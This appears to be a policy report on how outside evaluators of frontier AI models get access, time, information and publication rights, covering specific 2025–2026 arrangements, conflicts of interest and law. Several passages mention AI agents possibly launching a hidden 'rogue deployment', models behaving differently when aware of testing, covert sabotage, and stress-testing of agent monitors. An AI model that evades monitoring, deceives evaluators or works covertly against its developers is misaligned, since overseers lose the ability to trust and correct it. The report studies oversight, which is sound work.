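| Developer's results | Statements about the tests, including conflicting results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
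| Safeguards | A list, with the design and measured performance of the filters | Nothing more | Filter thresholds, safety training data and rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 for step changes or for cases where the release decision depends on the outside result. They also think developers could provide AL2 now without much added security risk.

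A single label for access can mislead, because a developer may offer deep access in one row and little in another. An evaluator with log-probabilities needs fewer samples, which partly makes up for a short deadline. But extra documents help little if the evaluator has no time to read them, and even a complete description of the training data would not make a hidden backdoor easy to find through queries alone.

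### Four levels of assurance

In the same month, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of a whole company. These levels describe how much confidence others can place in an audit's conclusion, while the similarly named Access Levels describe what the evaluator receives.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
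|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, some documents, and the company's own statements | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyber attack | Skills that need sophisticated elicitation, undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals, safety documents, staff interviews, and repeats of some company tests | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Problems in areas nobody sampled, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
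| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

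Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable. With enough investment, they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year and thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

A specialist with AL3 access to one model for six weeks may learn a great deal about that model. But if the company runs a more dangerous version internally and doesn't tell her, any conclusion she draws about the company's overall risk would deserve little confidence. The opposite problem can occur when a company opens its records to an auditor who lacks the skill to draw out the model's best performance.

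Charnock and colleagues count reasoning traces as "black-box" access, meaning access from outside the model, while Brundage and colleagues' glossary of access types counts them as "gray-box". Brundage and colleagues still expect auditors to have these traces even at AAL-1. A safety report should therefore list what the evaluator could access instead of relying on either label.

### What the EU Code requires

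Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code applies to everyone who evaluates a model under it, inside or outside the company. It requires four things:

1. **Access** adequate for the evaluation, including, as appropriate, internals, reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company must weigh the risk to the model's security and protect against it.
2. **Information**, including the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate for the risk and the method.
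3. **Time** to design or adapt the tests, run them, fix faults and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example that suits most risks and methods.
4. **Resources**, including computing power for long runs and repeats, enough staff, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that lower scores.

The Code does not state when evaluators must get access to a model's internals or training data. Charnock and colleagues match their level AL1 to the Code's standard of "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. This is their own interpretation, based on what companies have disclosed, and they accept that others may read the Code differently.

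Evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code accepts any of the following as evidence of either: a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, a published and recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. Evaluators who need to see commercial secrets must agree to protect them. The company may not undermine the tests by storing or analysing the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers without permission.

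Under the Code, a company must bring in outside evaluators unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or the company can't find anyone qualified. To rely on the second exception, it must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then treat the missing outside evidence as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, though the Code does not specify how much weight to give it. Qualified evaluators may turn down an offer of only one week and ordinary query access to the model, so the AI Office should ask what terms the company offered before it accepts that nobody was available.

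### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

| Assessment | Time | Model versions and reasoning | Information | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and AISI on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Less than a week | A version before release | No details in Charnock and colleagues' account | Little time to adapt tests or repeat failed ones |
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | Access from four weeks before release | GPT-5 with its reasoning traces | Background information and answers to an "assurance checklist" | METR did not assess weapons or other misuse |
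| Other outside teams on GPT-5, 2025 | No figure in OpenAI's account | Early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards, with reasoning for several teams | Selected test results | OpenAI chose the results it shared |
| METR's pilot at four companies, 2026 | February to March | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw reasoning | Non-public facts on capabilities, internal use and monitoring | The pilot covered misalignment in internal use |
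| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | No figure in METR's list of what it received | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, both through an interface, with raw reasoning | A guide to OpenAI's harness and updated answers to a questionnaire | The list does not include fine-tuning, internals or training data |

Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most a quarter of the 20 days that the Code gives as an example. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 also had only a week. These cases don't prove a breach, because the Code does not make 20 days a fixed minimum and Sonnet 4 came out before the Code. But Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators who have three weeks or less to find mainly obvious problems, because they usually can't build new tests or software for the model in that time. Apollo was concerned that Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might reflect its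 awareness of being tested, which is hard to investigate in a few days.

METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks. It also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, which made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. The answers gave METR information it couldn't have got from the model alone, but part of its assurance depended on OpenAI answering accurately. Outside readers can't examine those answers in full. METR's Lucas Sato said that METR had removed details of the checklist and some longer extracts of reasoning from the public report, but that no redaction affected the conclusions.

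OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the other GPT-5 assessments. Teams working on cyber security and biosecurity tested the model with and without safeguards. OpenAI also gave a panel of biology experts a helpful-only version and asked them to try their own scenarios, then judge how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. By default, though, OpenAI offers evaluators the version it intends to release, with deeper access when it considers this necessary.

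In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and information about how their staff used and monitored them, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge (*Progress Report March*, 2026). Such a conclusion depends on examining the companies' internal monitoring, which an evaluator could not do by testing only public products.

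In January, Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely if ever received reasoning traces. The pilot has made that part of their description out of date, and METR again had the raw reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the best-documented cases all involve METR, which concentrates on autonomy and loss of control, so they provide little evidence about the access that specialists in biological weapons now get.

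Evaluators can sometimes work without the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the assessments of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having no company involvement. Anyone can download, examine or fine-tune those models. The evaluator still lacks the developer's training records and internal results, and any warning comes after the release.

### Practical limits and what it would cost to ease them

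**Security of model weights.** Anyone who stole a model's weights (its parameters) could run the model without safeguards. Evaluators seldom need their own copy, because the developer can let them fine-tune the model or read its internals through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer has to build and guard that interface, however, and log-probabilities can still reveal details of the model's design. Evaluators can also work on site, which requires travel and supervision.

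A secure enclave could protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests. The non-profit OpenMined has tried its software for this with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. The parties also have to be online at the same time.

Giving outside evaluators access creates a risk of leaks. An evaluator who learns how to get round a filter holds information that criminals would want, and one who works for several developers might unintentionally carry trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts, access limited to each person's task, and logs of what people open. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audits also use the "clean teams" that companies use when planning a merger, whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Each of these measures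 takes staff time and makes it harder for evaluators to share what they learn with each other.

Leaks can also harm the evaluator. If the developer trains a later model on the evaluator's private questions, those questions become useless, and Brundage and colleagues report that companies often will not promise to avoid this. OpenAI agreed to keep no record of some evaluators' GPT-5 tests. This protects the questions, but it leaves the developer without records that could help it investigate misuse by an evaluator.

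To support an outside evaluation, a developer's engineers have to set up access and answer questions during the busiest weeks before a release. The developer can reduce this work by having one contact person handle all requests and by using standard terms such as AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations. The contact role takes up part of an employee's time, and standard terms may not suit an unusual test. Developers can also cover computing costs by giving evaluators free tokens, as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have done for METR.

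Some tests are too large for outside evaluators to repeat. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with downloadable parameters, it fine-tuned the model to estimate the worst that an attacker could do with it. Few outsiders had the equipment to do the same, so OpenAI instead had outside reviewers assess its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure after their comments, and published the suggestions it had accepted and its reasons for rejecting others. Such a review requires fewer resources than repeating the experiment, but it can miss coding errors.

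The Frontier Model Forum notes that few people combine skill at eliciting a model's capabilities with deep knowledge of a dangerous field. Presumably even fewer hold the security clearance needed for nuclear weapons work, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some material. A lead evaluator can hire specialists for particular parts of the work, while a government institute handles anything classified. This takes more coordination, and the public has to trust a verdict without seeing the evidence for it. Governments also struggle to match private salaries, so their institutes may have long queues of evaluations.

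A longer evaluation leaves more time for the model to change before release. Brundage and colleagues describe updates during testing that invalidated earlier results, and providers that switched to weaker versions without notice when their systems were overloaded. The developer can keep the tested version available, use a hash or hardware attestation to prove it is unchanged, and then give evaluators the final version for a shorter set of repeat tests. This uses extra computing power and may delay the release by several days. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to lapse automatically after a material change, which would require continuous monitoring and an agreed definition of "material".

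If five teams each request a system prompt, a harness guide and an explanation of the safeguards, the developer does the same work five times. It could instead prepare one set of documents for all of them. OpenAI has a harness guide for outside assessors in general, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it updated answers it had already given in METR's pilot. An error in shared documents could mislead every team, so evaluators should still choose their own tests, even if some of these overlap. Two teams that reach the same result by different methods provide better evidence than one team, and the overlap requires only extra staff time and computing.

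## Who pays outside evaluators and what they may publish

Outside evaluators who see confidential material usually can't publish all of it, so readers get their conclusion with only part of the evidence. Readers can still judge how far to trust the conclusion if they know the terms the evaluators worked under, because those terms determine whether the evaluators could have found a problem and whether they were free to report it.

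### Trusting a conclusion without its evidence

A favorable result applies only to what the developer let the evaluator examine, so evaluators should also state which requests for access the developer refused.

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may soften its findings to keep the work. CNBC (2026) quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, on what an auditor would worry about after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Favours can have the same effect. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, though it takes no other payment from them or their employees.

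A developer's power to block a report damages trust even if the developer seldom uses it. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews, four find serious problems, and the developer blocks those four. Readers see six honest, favourable reviews and cannot tell that there were four more. If the developer had announced all ten in advance, readers would at least notice that four never appeared.

A power to redact is narrower, and the harm it does depends on what the developer may remove and whether the evaluator may tell readers about it. If the evaluator has to keep quiet about a cut, readers may mistake a partial account for a complete one. Reporting the cut and explaining how it affects the evaluator's conclusion gives readers a reason for caution.

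METR's statements about withheld evidence have varied widely in strength. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk from its models, it saw drafts with and without the redactions and judged the redactions justified on balance. In its 2026 report on agents inside four companies, METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Both statements help readers who trust METR, because METR had seen the material.

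METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers an Anthropic report that relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and a staff survey on how people used the models. METR tried to mark which of its own conclusions drew on non-public evidence, so readers know where they are relying on METR's word. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

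Documents also leave things out. An engineer may know that a test was rushed or that a manager overruled an objection, and may tell an evaluator if the company allows the conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argued that employees can point out what an outsider has failed to ask about (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

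Developers' fear of leaks has some basis, because attackers target evaluators. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The hardest disputes are about facts that are both trade secrets and evidence of risk, such as how a developer trained a model.

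### The summer pilot at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to stress-test the system that monitors the company's own agents. Reuters reported that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

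OpenAI received a full 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not disclose those redactions independently, although they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. They expected more openness in future evaluations.

Under these terms, the bad news is easier to believe than the good news. OpenAI had no obvious reason to let the evaluators exaggerate its weaknesses, so readers can believe that the reported weaknesses existed, though they can't tell whether the summary describes the worst of them. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

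A detailed public list of holes in a monitoring system would help attackers, which is a good reason to publish only a summary. It is a much weaker reason to hide the fact that something was redacted, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from a statement such as "OpenAI removed two paragraphs that support our main finding."

Investigators from METR and Redwood also examined OpenAI's records of the attack on Hugging Face that summer. METR accepted no payment for the work. The investigators first had two days on site and were invited back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material and so little time that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement than human researchers.

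### METR inside Anthropic

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Outsiders would see safety information that the company could not make public, and would publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

Infobae reported that the team has six people, with company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. The six work under enforceable agreements and may not share confidential material with the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

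METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that they defined beforehand. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

The ban on disclosing architecture could matter in some assessments. If a future model did part of its reasoning outside text, its architecture would help show how much evaluators could miss by reading only the text. METR's right to discuss limits on its work would be especially useful then, because METR could at least tell readers that a gap existed.

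These terms are much better than those Anthropic and OpenAI sought earlier, when both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. As recently as September, when METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text.

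Anthropic offers most evaluators less than it offers METR. It is developing three levels:

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute in public | None |
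| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. The guarantee that a review will be published is therefore weakest in the field where a rule-out claim may matter most. Details about pathogens need protection, which a narrow right to redact them would provide without a right to block the whole review. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once the current review is over.

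In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The work, which involves staff from Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays Accenture for it. NPR reported that Accenture's evaluators would have employee-like access, but by mid-October METR was the only evaluator on the third level, and Reuters described Anthropic's other partnerships as early-stage, with more limited rights. Anyone who relies on a report from Accenture will need to check which terms applied to it.

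Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The two are similar in the access they give, but Anthropic selects its own evaluators, while bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank that dislikes their methods cannot choose a different authority.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, evaluators may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for them. The agreements differ in subject and terms, and the blogger thezvi quotes many of the terms at length.

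| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run, access and resources |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests for the later stages of training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027. No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
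| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

The published terms are most detailed for Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Its reports will list the questions it could not assess.

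What employees say is harder to publish. If an engineer tells Apollo, for example, that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, such as from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also means OpenAI learns what its employees have said, and in a small team it might be able to guess who said it.

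The arrangements differ most in what happens to evidence that a developer does not want to release:

| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Four evaluators at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Internal monitoring of agents | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A separate agreed subject for each evaluator |
| Money | METR takes no fees from AI developers | METR planned to use its own funds | METR takes no fees. OpenAI supplies computing power to Apollo and Transluce |
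| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Staff approved by OpenAI, for Apollo and Transluce |
| Publication | A broad summary | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports from Apollo, and limits on what Transluce can publish |
| Redaction | Sensitive information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | For Apollo, confidential information, including supporting evidence |
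| Disclosure of redactions | Not independently | Yes, and METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain their effect |

### The gap between the agreements and Altman's pledge

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in expanding access for outside evaluators and promised them "employee-like access". Critics think the November agreements fall well short of that. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and Von Arx said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

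Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the evaluation teams. It can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, technical infeasibility or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it has an interest in the matter, but the evaluators themselves announced many of these terms.

Another objection is that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

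OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and focused on the tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims.

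The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, because an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to have a substantive conversation with a colleague. The agreements are still worth having, as thezvi also says. Apollo can discuss redactions that METR and Redwood could not discuss in the summer, and it has stronger rights to publish than SecureBio has at Anthropic. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. The follow-on work with Transluce and the second METR assessment, whose scope the two sides have yet to settle, will be early evidence of whether the terms improve.

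ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under a White House accord. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord commits companies to much less than the pledge does, so a company that measures itself against the accord can say it has met its commitments.

### Three dismissals and two accounts

A few weeks before it announced the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In early October, the three published a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and support open discussion between internal and external safety staff, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

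Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for his warnings that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

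Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. In the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the letter described and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private. They agreed with the letter that models need to be monitored, and said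 contracts with outside evaluators were nearly ready.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts because OpenAI has not published the evidence it says it has, and the researchers cannot prove a motive. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but this is evidence of the company's reputation rather than of what happened.

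Employees who might speak to an evaluator have to decide what to do without knowing either. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. If OpenAI's account is true, a careful employee still doesn't know exactly where the line was. OpenAI's list of approved staff could help, because people on it have clear permission to talk, but it discourages everyone else, including anyone who knows about a problem managers have missed. Anthropic lets staff share anything outside the excluded categories, which gives more people permission, though an employee might still hesitate if a fact is close to one of those categories.

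### Fees, favours and other business

A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture would have trouble meeting that standard because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025 and promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. A damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. NPR found that the companies' press releases about the evaluation partnership did not address this conflict.

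Anthropic's own conditions include that an evaluator be independent, with no equity in the company it assesses and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, so it may pass a test of dependence while still having a strong interest in the result. Anthropic's condition may not cover that interest, although the open letter's standard does.

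Anthropic has said that it pays Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. With a pooled fund, an evaluator's income would no longer depend on satisfying a single developer. Developers who paid into the pool could still influence evaluators if they chose who got the work.

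OpenAI's programme also involves commercial ties. According to thezvi, the technology news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. He thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The work may make the models safer, but it doesn't count as an independent check the way Apollo's reports do.

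Donations can make an evaluator less dependent on the companies it assesses. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. With that money it can refuse fees and could probably turn down a bad offer, but it still needs developers' permission to see unreleased models. METR also had fewer than 50 full-time employees in October, so it could not replace large firms such as Accenture everywhere, even if developers wanted it to.

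Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave nobody competent to do the work. Disclosing the ties and keeping the people who have them away from the final verdict is a reasonable minimum.

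Some evaluators already publish this information in a standard form, AEF-1, which includes questions about conflicts of interest and test conditions. In its disclosure for OpenAI's Astra model, SecureBio reported that it received four of the five agreed business days and narrowed its assessment. Disclosure lets readers give less weight to a rushed result, but it does not give the evaluator more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, says such cases arise because the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be.

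### What American law requires

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is not legally binding, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document, under which each company is meant to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. According to CNBC, it was still unclear in October who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would get and how they would report. A company could hire a friendly firm, give it a narrow question and still claim to have met the commitment.

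US Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill relies on independent verification organisations, which the policy non-profit Fathom proposed in 2025. Under Fathom's model, the government would license these private bodies to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. OpenAI has said it supports this part of the bill. In October the Act was still a proposal, so it placed no duties on developers.

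California went further in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that Anthropic had already supported and that OpenAI endorsed the same day. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, which a quote in CNBC's report describes as the first in the nation. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The framework and registry help settle who is fit to audit, but they do not by themselves require a developer to hire an auditor, open its records or accept publication of the result.

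Around the end of September, NPR reported that no law required developers to use outside evaluators. Illinois SB 315 may be an exception, but only if it requires developers to commission an outside audit and that requirement is already in force. How useful it is to readers would also depend on whether it gives them the right to see the auditor's findings. Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards using verification organisations, and Massachusetts is considering independent safety evaluations more broadly.

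Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping" their work to keep their business. Licensing would help if the government revoked the licences of evaluators that did careless work. But if developers could still choose and pay any licensed evaluator, they could favour the most lenient one. To remove evaluators' incentive to be lenient, a law would have to have someone else assign the evaluator, or at least stop a developer from replacing one after an unfavourable report.

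Under the EU Code, much of the evidence from outside evaluations stays with the developer and the AI Office. American lawmakers could require developers to let auditors publish their conclusions, list what they were not allowed to examine and disclose every redaction. None of these requirements would force a developer to reveal a trade secret.
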